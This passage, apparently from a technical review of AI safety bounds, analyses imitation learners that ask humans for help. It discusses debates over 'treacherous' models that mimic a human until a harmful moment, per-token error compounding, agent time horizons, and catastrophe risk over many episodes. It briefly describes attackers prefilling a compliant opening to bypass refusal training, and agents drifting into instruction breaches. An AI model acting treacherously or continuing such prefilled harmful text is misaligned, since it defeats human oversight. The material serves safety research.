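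Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bounds effectively grow with the fourth power of 1/w. The authors also acknowledge that choosing α requires an estimate of w, for which they can offer no general guidance, and that in many settings no computer model will match the human exactly. Theorem 5 is best read as a qualitative guarantee, since it provides no usable number for a real harm. It shows that an imitator can start out knowing nothing, learn in a world that never restarts, and still make a harm arbitrarily unlikely if the harm is unlikely enough under the human.

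A developer could get a more useful number from the (1 + θ) factors themselves. If the θs along a run add up to S, the product of these factors is at most e^S, so the imitator gives that run at most e^S times the human's probability. For a harm with a probability of one in a billion under the human, the product reaches a billion when S is between 21 and 30, depending on how evenly the uncertainty is spread. S is also the expected number of requests for help, so a few dozen requests are enough for the bound to guarantee nothing. With 487 requests, as in the travel agency, the product would be more than 10¹⁴⁶.

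Early uncertainty need not count towards this total if the imitator begins by only watching, because the ratio is exactly 1 while the human makes every choice. Later, the human could take over permanently in any run where S reached a set limit. That would cap the factor at every length, as long as the true model stayed on the shortlist. The human would have to remain available, and an imitator that still had much to learn would soon hand back the work.

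### How many questions would it need to ask?

Cohen presented an early version of the work in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a learned model doesn't pursue goals of its own. The most important candidate models here are treacherous ones, which predict the human correctly until a moment when a false prediction would do serious harm. The imitator defends against them by asking the human whenever models on the shortlist disagree. Much of the discussion under the post was about how many questions that would take.

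Christiano described a hard case with 1,000 equally plausible models, one of them correct, and 1,000 dangerous decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 false models agree on a catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. At each of the other decisions, a single false model disagrees with the correct action. The learner always sees one model disagreeing with all the rest, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w, which is enormous if w is anything like Christiano's guess for a person.

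Cohen noted that the decisions aren't quite alike, because the learner eliminates some false models along the way, but he accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound was worse than 1/w. He still found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. He argued that if the learner first saw a paragraph of somebody's writing, at least half of the false models that started with more weight than the true model would have predicted something else. While that continues, each observation removes a large share of the false models, and the number of questions grows only with log(1/w). Eventually only models that predict the human well would remain, and the number of questions would then depend on how much weight the treacherous ones had relative to the true model.

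Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and models that make definite predictions. The algorithm drops every model with a prior weight below w, then adds up the prior weights of the remaining models that predict each action. It takes the action with the larger total if the totals differ by more than m, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign models, or if the smaller total is zero. Otherwise, it asks the human.

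Removing all the malign models would change the difference between the totals by at most m, so they can't decide a vote that is won by more than m. When the vote is closer than that, asking the human eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log₂(1/m) questions, the remaining weight is down to about m. From then on each question eliminates at least one model, and only about m/w can be left. The number of questions is therefore of order

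log(1/m) + m/w.

If m is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, the total is about a thousand questions instead of a million. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. For humans who act partly at random, he expected the number to grow as (m/w)², which would be a million questions in this example, because treachery could then consist of slight shifts in probability.

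Kosoy thought that removing the simplifying assumptions was mostly a technical matter, but Cohen was less sure. A series of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, which can't happen if each is either 0 or 1. For example, the t^(2/3) bound in Theorem 4 allows θ to shrink towards zero while the total keeps rising. The algorithm also assumes that predictions based only on harmless models are safe, but Kosoy pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even when each one comes from a different harmless model.

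### The ratio of treacherous to correct models

The main disagreement was about the size of m/w. Christiano thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising for the correct one to need 100 more bits than a treacherous one. That would give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰ times the prior weight, and the learner might need about 10³⁰ questions.

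Cohen guessed that the difference went the other way, because a treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to deviate, so the part that predicts the human should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a much longer one, which may be the accurate model of the human. He added that if Cohen were right, the simplest model would already be safe and nobody would need such an elaborate method. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

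Cohen also argued that a few heavily weighted treacherous models could be stopped with few questions, since one question exposes a false prediction however much weight is behind it. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there must be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the correct one, because adding useless bits to the first produces others. Cohen accepted this but still expected many of them to deviate at the same important moments, in which case one question would eliminate them all. He reasoned that spreading their deviations over different moments would help the other treacherous models by exhausting the human's patience, but no single model would gain by it. Christiano thought that competent models would find the moments when the learner was unlikely to ask, and they did not settle the point.

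Kosoy came to agree that the ratio might be very large under a prior that favors short programs. She sketched a different prior, intended to remove the treacherous models' advantage. Christiano was wary because a treacherous model might exploit any flaw left in the prior, while Kosoy was more hopeful that a good enough prior would work.

The number of plausible false models matters more than the loose constants in the theorems. Better proofs could reduce the powers of 1/α and 1/w, but Christiano's hard case shows that no proof can eliminate the dependence on that number. How many such models there are for a real person is an empirical question about priors, and neither side had any measurements.

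### How close to the human is close enough?

Christiano also asked what it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within (1 + ε) times the human's. He suspected that this needs at least about 1/ε questions. Cohen doubted that anyone could do better, though he hadn't convinced himself that it was impossible. Cohen thought his approach could achieve such a bound but had not proved it. His closest bound had a constant factor of about 40 and also depended on w. He gave a 75% probability that this was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm.

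A factor of 40 would be tolerable for a single use and a very rare harm, and Kosoy asked why Christiano needed anything stronger. Christiano had in mind a scheme in which many imitated humans each answer part of one big question. If one computation makes N calls to the imitator, the factors can multiply to (1 + ε)^N, as they do over the tokens of one output. If ε is 1/N, the product stays below 2.72.

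Christiano therefore thought that ε might have to be as small as 1/N, and Cohen doubted that a larger value would work. If the number of questions is at least about 1/ε, a computation with N calls then needs about N questions. The human would have to answer roughly as many questions as the imitator, so the imitator would be useful only if it went on to do many such computations. Christiano suggested that an imitator might avoid this by learning from what the human would have done in other parts of the computation, but neither worked out how.

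Cohen told a commenter that his bound on the KL divergence would not approach zero with any amount of data. Another commenter asked about schemes that train each new imitator on the output of people assisted by the previous one. Cohen expected the bounds to carry over from one stage to the next but to grow.

### From a list of models to a neural network

Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Ordinary training produces a single network, not a ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy suggested building a list by training a population of networks from random starting points, perhaps with added noise, and having the system ask for help when the networks' outputs differ.

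The weakness of this proposal is that the networks may all be wrong in the same way. One commenter cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and expected the similarity to increase with size. The formal guarantee requires only one correct model on the shortlist, since a single dissenting model is enough to reduce an action's probability. A population of networks may not contain even one, and then unanimous agreement doesn't show that an action is safe. (Christiano raised the opposite worry as well, that many such systems might all stop and wait for help at once.)

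## Whether language models fail at a constant rate per token

Several earlier calculations gave every token the same chance of going wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, used the same assumption to argue that language models are "doomed". In his argument, each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and nothing later brings it back. The probability that an answer of T tokens is correct is then

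P(correct) = (1 − e)^T.

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun (2024) repeated the formula in slides for a talk at Harvard and concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

LeCun's formula looks like the coupling bound, but it needs a stronger assumption because it predicts the actual success rate, while the bound only needs the gap at each token to stay below some limit. Let eₜ be the chance that the text leaves the set of correct answers at token t, given that it hasn't left before. This is called the hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until something fails. The probability of a correct answer is always the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_T), even if the errors depend on one another. The argument therefore depends on whether eₜ stays the same as the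 text gets longer.

The definition of leaving the set of correct answers also matters, because a model can write a wrong number, correct it and still finish with a correct answer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from in trained systems that work with a verifier.

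### Errors at a few key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry almost no risk. Grammar and the preceding words largely determine them, and they get easier to predict as the text goes on. The risk is in k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. This gives two error rates:

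P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(T−k).

They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Suppose the model makes an error at 1% of key tokens and never elsewhere. A 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens is then correct 40% of the time, about 10,000 times as often as in LeCun's version. (Voting among several samples can reduce e_key further if the samples go wrong in different places.)

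How fast success falls after that depends on how k grows:

| Growth of k, starting from 90 key tokens in 1,000 | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| In proportion to T | 0.01% |
| As the square root of T | 6% |
| No further growth | 40% |

In the first row, the decay is still exponential, but with a smaller e. Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow more slowly than T and perhaps to stop growing, since even a long book relies on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that they based these curves on other people's results and did not fit them to data. The 9% figure is a share of all tokens, which fits the first row at least as well as the others. The first row also seems the most realistic for an agent. A coding agent that works twice as long will probably issue about twice as many commands, any of which could delete a database.

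### Error rates that rise with length

Some experiments have found the opposite, that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task that required no planning. The prompt assigned a number to each word in a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

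To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

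Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, because until then there are no mistakes in the history. It therefore matters for harms that accumulate, but not for harm done entirely by one command.

Reasoning seems to remove the effect. Qwen3 models that think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern of the preceding text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns helps. Thinking models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the error rate per step is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

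*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the constant-rate formula directly on five leading models, including GPT-5. Without calculators or other tools, the models worked on three kinds of repetitive problem: moving each letter of a string one place along the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. For most lengths, each model attempted about 100 problems, and an answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

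The constant rate failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which Hou and colleagues call the accuracy cliff. It ranged from 7 to 344 steps, far too short for the models to have run out of room in their context windows. Four cliff-shaped formulas fitted the data about equally well. Hou and colleagues mainly use

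accuracy = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1)),

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is a basic error rate and α measures how fast errors accumulate. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Suppose α is 1.05 and the cliff is at 100 steps. Accuracy is then 88% at 10 steps. A constant rate estimated from those short problems predicts 61% at 40 steps, but the formula gives 12%.

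Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. Earlier mistakes in the answer can't explain the cliff, though, because a single mistake already makes the answer wrong. A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain it either, since that makes success fall more slowly than a constant rate would. So the hazard must rise even in answers that have been right so far, or be higher from the start on longer problems. (Mistakes in a model's hidden reasoning might also contribute.)

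In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) relates the accumulation of errors to the structure of the task. The theory gives an upper limit on the accumulated error when each part of the output depends only on nearby parts, and a lower limit when distant parts depend on one another. But task structure can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also collapses in the letter task, where no position depends on any other.

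### Half-lives and time horizons

Performance at adding numbers without a calculator is a poor predictor of how an agent performs over a day of computer work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures longer tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They attribute the growth of time horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which LeCun's argument leaves out.

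Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a constant hazard fits these results well. If each minute of human time brings the same chance of failure, every agent has a half-life, and one that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of the tasks of that length.

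Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. In this curve the chance of success is exp[−(t/s)^k], where t is the time the task takes a human, s sets the scale and k determines the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The fitted value of k was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

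*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't support that conclusion. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Overall success drops to 75% at 10 minutes, but between 100 and 200 minutes it falls only from 47% to 44%. The hazard seems to have almost disappeared, although it is constant within every task, because by 100 minutes nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

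Zhao avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, two successful runs of a 10-minute task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult 20-minute task. This holds for each task, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks that stays the same at every length. If both 10-minute runs succeed more often than the single 20-minute run, the hazard rises within tasks, and if they succeed less often, it falls.

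In METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older of two data sets, the hazard seemed to rise. The newer data were less consistent, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one that continues, which nobody can check without observing the same task at several lengths. An apparent rise could instead mean that long tasks get harder for models faster than they do for people.

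Many failures also recur when an agent repeats the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, whereas about 60% would have if runs were independent. Zhao takes these figures from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A 50% success rate therefore describes a collection of tasks better than any one of them. A harmful failure might likewise occur almost every time on a few unusual prompts and never on the others.

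### From one failure in two to one in a million

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

We can learn very little about rare failures from this. The table shows how short a task would have to be for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours to fail once in a hundred or once in a million attempts. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with a slope that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon.

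| Assumed success curve | One failure in 100 | One failure in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 84 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 16 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Constant hazard | 23 minutes | 0.14 seconds |
| Weibull, rising hazard (k = 2) | 3.3 hours | 2 minutes |

All four curves give the same horizon at 50%, but at one failure in a million the longest and shortest horizons differ by a factor of more than six million. Most of these horizons are meaningless, since nobody assigns tasks that take a tenth of a second. Other uncertainties are small by comparison. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times could move the 50% horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

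METR doesn't report even a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit the existing data about equally well, yet the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. The smooth curves may also be wrong about short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so giving an agent shorter tasks in that range may not make it much more reliable.

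### From mistakes to harm

Most failed tasks are harmless, as when the agent runs out of time or its program doesn't work. Harm may follow a different pattern, so even a perfect model of mistakes wouldn't be enough to determine how the risk of harm grows with output length.

A set of dangerous instructions might take 500 tokens. If a model gave each token a probability of one half, it would produce that exact text with probability of about 10⁻¹⁵¹. This doesn't show that the model is safe, because many other texts would do the same harm, and because one half is an average over tokens with very different probabilities. The first few may be very unlikely and the rest almost certain, since a reply that begins by agreeing to help most naturally continues by helping. Arbuzov and colleagues describe something similar for ordinary mistakes, where the text after a wrong key token stays consistent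 with it and the result is fluent but wrong.

Safety training can leave this weakness in place if it mainly teaches a model to begin its reply with a refusal. An attacker who can supply the first words of a compliant answer may then get the model to write the rest.

Suppose the human always refuses a certain request, but the model begins to comply with probability 0.001 and always finishes once it begins. Averaged over a 1,000-token reply, the risk is one in a million per token. Applying that rate to a 10,000-token reply predicts a risk of about 1%, but the true risk is still 0.1%. A developer who tested only the later tokens of replies that began with a refusal would find no risk. In this example, risk grows with the number of replies, not their length. If each reply is an independent chance to begin complying, a conversation with 100 such requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful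 reply.

The additive bound covers this case because the model departs from the human at a point that the human also reaches. It covers an attacker's opening only if someone has measured the gap on such openings. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of that gap, since people rarely start to give dangerous instructions and then stop mid-sentence.

Long sessions could also make harm more likely if behaviour drifts. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in agents that did simulated household tasks, shopped online and answered research questions. They also cite earlier work in which larger models' personalities shifted more over long conversations. These results concern mistakes and personality, so they don't show that agents become less safe over time. But an agent that has ignored one instruction might be more likely to ignore the next.

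A simple example shows how much that would matter. In each turn, an agent has a 0.1% chance of a first minor breach of its instructions. Serious harm is possible only after a breach, with a 1% chance in each later turn. Tests of 10 turns would find serious harm in 0.044% of runs. At a constant rate, that implies 0.44% for runs of 100 turns, but the true figure is 3.5%. The risk at first grows roughly with the square of the length, because both the breach and the later harm have to occur within the run.

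Tests could detect such a rise by recording when each run first goes wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a suitable method to a different event. It follows agents for up to 20 steps, records when each one makes a "claim" that ends its episode, and fits a model in which the probability of a claim can differ at every step. Applied to each run's first harmful action instead, the same analysis would show whether the risk is higher early or late in a run.

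### Which constant-rate calculations survive

A constant rate is still safe to use as an upper limit, as in the coupling bound, if the hazard does not exceed it at any token.

An average rate per token also bounds the risk if it is measured on outputs of the full length. By the union bound, the probability that an output of T tokens contains at least one harmful token is at most T times the average rate of harmful tokens. This bound can greatly overstate the risk, because it counts a reply with 500 harmful tokens 500 times. Counting only the first harmful token in each output removes the overcounting.

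Extrapolating from short outputs to long ones is much less reliable. It overestimates the risk if the danger is concentrated at the start or in a few key decisions, and underestimates it if accuracy drops sharply beyond some length or if serious harm usually follows an earlier slip. METR's data don't show which error to expect for agents, and they measure failed tasks rather than harm. A developer who wants to know the risk of ten-hour sessions therefore has to test ten-hour sessions, which are far slower and more expensive to repeat than short ones.

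## Repeated episodes

A copy that gets through one episode safely starts another. If it runs M episodes, the union bound adds up their risks:

Pr(any harm in M episodes) ≤ M · (P(B) + TV),

where the human's risk P(B) and the distance TV are those of a single episode.

Suppose the human never causes the harm and the gap is at most one in a million per token. An episode of 1,000 tokens then has a risk of at most 0.1%. The bound rises to 10% after a copy has run 100 episodes and to 100% after 1,000, when it no longer limits the risk at all. If every token carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the actual chance of harm is 9.5% after 100 episodes and 63% after 1,000.

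Past that point, M · (P(B) + TV) still limits the average number of harmful episodes, here to one per copy.

The chance of any harm can be much lower than the average number of harmful episodes. Suppose the model deletes files in every episode on one unusual kind of computer, which one customer in a thousand owns, and never on any other kind. A copy that serves a single customer for a thousand episodes then has a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, compared with 63% if failures were independent between episodes. The average is still one harmful episode per copy, because each affected copy causes a thousand.

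### Why a guarantee with no T in it still runs out

For a harm that the human never commits, the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues limits the risk to 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n per episode, however long the episode is. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of recordings and δ is the allowance for an unlucky set of recordings. Applying the union bound to this theorem gives a limit on the number of episodes. The total risk stays below 1 only while

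M < n / (2 log(|Π|/δ)).

The allowance δ counts once, however large M is, because a frozen model comes from a single set of recordings. With two or more candidate policies, 2 log(|Π|/δ) exceeds 1, so the guarantee covers fewer deployed episodes than there were demonstrations. The table uses δ = 0.01.

| Candidate policies | Recordings | Episodes until the bound reaches 1% | Episodes until it reaches 1 |
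|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 940 | 94,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 270 | 27,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 million | 21 | 2,100 |
| All settings of 70 billion 16-bit parameters | 1.4 billion | less than one | less than one |

With a million candidate policies, keeping the bound below 1 for the running example's billion episodes would take about 37 billion recordings. Keeping it below 1% would take 3.7 trillion.

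A developer cannot avoid the limit by treating a copy's thousand episodes as one long episode, even though the theorem's bound does not depend on length. Each recording would also have to be a thousand episodes long, so a million ordinary recordings would make only a thousand long ones. With a million policies, the bound for the long episode is 3.7%, which equals the sum of the bounds for the thousand short ones.

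Better mathematics can't remove the limit entirely. Suppose one episode in 100 million begins with an emergency in which the human always pulls the same one of two levers, and the other lever causes the harm. The learner knows everything about the human except which lever they pull. With a million recordings, there is a 99% chance that none contains the emergency, in which case the learner can only guess. A deployment of a billion episodes will almost certainly include the emergency, about ten times on average. The chance of harm is therefore about 50%, even though the learner had only two policies to choose between.

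Foster and colleagues prove more generally that, for a harm that counts once per episode, no learner can guarantee an error rate that shrinks faster than 1/n, even when choosing between only two candidate policies. Consulting the human throughout the training episodes doesn't help, because the rare situation comes up no more often in those episodes than in recordings.

The last row of the table overstates the problem because many settings of a network's weights produce nearly the same behaviour. A more general version of the theorem counts only policies that differ noticeably. For softmax policies with d fixed features, it limits the squared Hellinger distance to roughly d/n, ignoring logarithms, so the guarantee covers roughly n/d episodes. If the same formula held for Chinchilla, with parameters in place of features, its 1.4 billion recordings would cover 0.02 of an episode. Real networks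 probably do better than such formulas imply.

The general version also has a term for misspecification, which doesn't shrink as recordings are added. If that term is one in a million, the guarantee can never cover more than a million episodes.

### Any harm, or more harm than humans would cause?

Suppose a human causes some harm in one episode in ten million. A perfect imitator of that human, with a total variation distance of zero, would cause it about 100 times in a billion episodes. The chance of no harm in any of them is e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Any correct upper bound on the chance of harm across all billion episodes must therefore be practically 1, and better imitation wouldn't lower it.

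People doing the same work would also cause 100 harms. Someone who wrote ten of these page-and-a-half texts a day, 200 days a year, would take 500,000 years to write a billion. A profession of half a million people would write that many in a year and cause about 100 such harms, and most people would probably call that profession safe.

So "will this harm ever happen?" and "will it happen more often than if humans did the work?" can have very different answers. We can use a multiplicative bound to answer the second question at any scale. If the imitator's probability of harm in each episode is at most c times the human's, its expected number of harms in M episodes is at most c times the human's expected number. Both expected numbers grow in proportion to M, so their ratio stays the same. With c = 2.7, the imitator causes at most 270 harms on average where humans would cause 100.

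The additive bound also gives a ratio that doesn't depend on M, but the ratio is usually too large to be useful. With a distance of 0.001 per episode, the bound allows 1,000,100 harms over a billion episodes in which humans would cause 100. When the human never causes the harm, as Cohen and Hutter assume for taking control of humanity and letting it die out, the two questions become the same, because any positive risk is more than the human's.

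Cohen and colleagues give a reason to care about ratios even for a single episode. They argue that a rise in probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Each adds about one percentage point, but the first doubles the risk and the second multiplies it by ten million. People keep most devastating events below 1%, so an event that is very unlikely under the human may be very bad.

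The ratio stays constant only if each harm happens within one episode. If a harm requires separate failures in ten episodes, each 2.7 times as likely under the imitator, the whole harm is 2.7¹⁰, or about 20,000, times as likely.

### Bounded and irreversible harms

The comparison with humans suits limited harms that somebody can repair or compensate for, such as a wrong invoice or a deleted file with a backup. An insurer can price a hundred such harms. The forum post *low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, because developers need time to correct them before anything irreversible happens.

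Even for bounded harms, comparing the system with a human doing "the same work" assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the system makes advice so cheap that people ask for a hundred times as much, total harm can rise a hundredfold while each episode remains as safe as a human's, as guaranteed. The benefits may rise too, so this needn't be a reason to object, but the system's total harm should be compared with the harm from the work humans would actually have done.

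When a catastrophe is irreversible, people need to know whether it will ever happen. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million per episode, there is a 50% chance of one within about seven million episodes. It is little comfort that human workers would be just as likely to cause one over the same number of episodes, particularly if they would never have completed that many.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, which can stand for an episode, their agent either acts or asks a human mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

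Plaut and colleagues distinguish this total from the average risk per round, which most learning theorists would try to reduce. The average can fall towards zero while the chance of catastrophe rises towards 1. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. After a billion rounds, the average risk per round is only about 2 in 100 million, but the chance of having avoided catastrophe is one in a billion.

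Plaut and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, defined here as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. For a mentor with a one-in-ten-million risk per round, this is a sensible measure over a thousand rounds, which the mentor survives with probability 99.99%. Over a billion rounds, the mentor's chance falls to 4 in 10⁴⁴, and the measure becomes useless because even an agent that causes a catastrophe immediately has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial in such cases. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run, and suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

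### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model repeats its mistakes. Suppose it mishandles a request that appears once in 10,000 episodes. If the million copies in the running example each run ten episodes a day, the model makes this mistake about 1,000 times a day, or 100,000 times over the billion episodes. If the developer notices and retrains the model after a week, the total is about 7,000.

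In principle, a learner could do much better by updating after every action. The earlier limit of log(1/w) on a Bayesian predictor's lifetime error applies across episodes as well as within them. With a million equally weighted models, one of them correct, the limit is 13.8 nats. Suppose that after each action by the imitator, the human labels the situation with the action a human would have taken, and the imitator updates on that label. The probability that the imitator takes an action the human never takes is then at most the KL divergence at that step. The expected number of such actions is therefore at most 13.8, however many episodes there are. By comparison, for a frozen model with a million candidate policies and a million recordings, the log-loss theorem allows about 37,000 harmful episodes in a billion.

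Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a version of DAgger. The limit on the total squared Hellinger error over all episodes doesn't depend on how many there are. Their limit is much higher, about 51,000 for 1,000-step episodes and the same million policies, because their algorithm learns each step separately. They describe this extra dependence on episode length as spurious when the steps share parameters.

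The main drawback of continued learning is the human labelling it requires. A human who labels every token does as much work as the imitator. With fewer labels, the learner may keep repeating uncorrected mistakes. Labels also arrive after the action, so they limit how often a harm recurs but do not prevent the first occurrence. Continued learning is therefore valuable for bounded harms, but it does not prevent a first mistake from causing irreversible harm.

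To prevent the first mistake, the learner has to ask before it acts. But Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which it asks tends to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe tends to 1, even if its mentor would never cause one.

In the paper's example, each round presents a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The range is divided into many equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. With 10,000 sections, and risk rising toward the middle as steeply as the example allows, a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 100 questions still has to guess in at least 99% of sections. Over a million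 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary, non-catastrophic setting. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies and updates them by asking the mentor at random moments. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar situation. The algorithm takes few wrong actions, and it takes them in situations similar to ones where the same action was right, so each adds little risk.

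As the planned number of rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help tend to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, notes that this may seem counterintuitive, because regret is a sum of terms that are never negative, at least when the mentor is optimal. The algorithm knows the number of rounds in advance and is more cautious when more are planned, so total regret can be lower for a longer run even though risk accumulates within each run.

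The rates depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table applies the published formulas to a billion rounds and omits constants and logarithmic factors. Including them would make the results worse.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Total regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |

A prompt for a language model would probably need far more than ten, so the result gives no useful figure for such a model. It does show that total risk can vanish without constant supervision.

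### What a reset undoes

Cohen and colleagues contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash, as most imitation theory in effect assumes, with one that has only one car. Deployed language models are somewhere in between. A new conversation clears the text the model has read and written, but it doesn't change the model's weights or undo anything the model has already done in the world.

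Clearing the text between episodes lowers the total risk when the danger comes from drift. The agent described earlier, which could do serious harm only after a minor breach of its instructions, did serious harm in 3.5% of 100-turn runs. Splitting each run into ten fresh runs of ten turns lowers the total risk to 0.44%. If the risk per token is constant, splitting doesn't change the total risk. For example, if each token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million tokens carry a 63% chance of harm whether they form one episode or a thousand.

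When the danger is concentrated at the start, resets increase the risk. The model that began to comply with a dangerous request in one reply out of a thousand has a 0.1% risk in one long reply, but about 1% in ten short ones. Resets also help an attacker who keeps trying. If someone makes the same request 500 times in one conversation, the earlier attempts are in the model's context, but they aren't if each request starts a new conversation.

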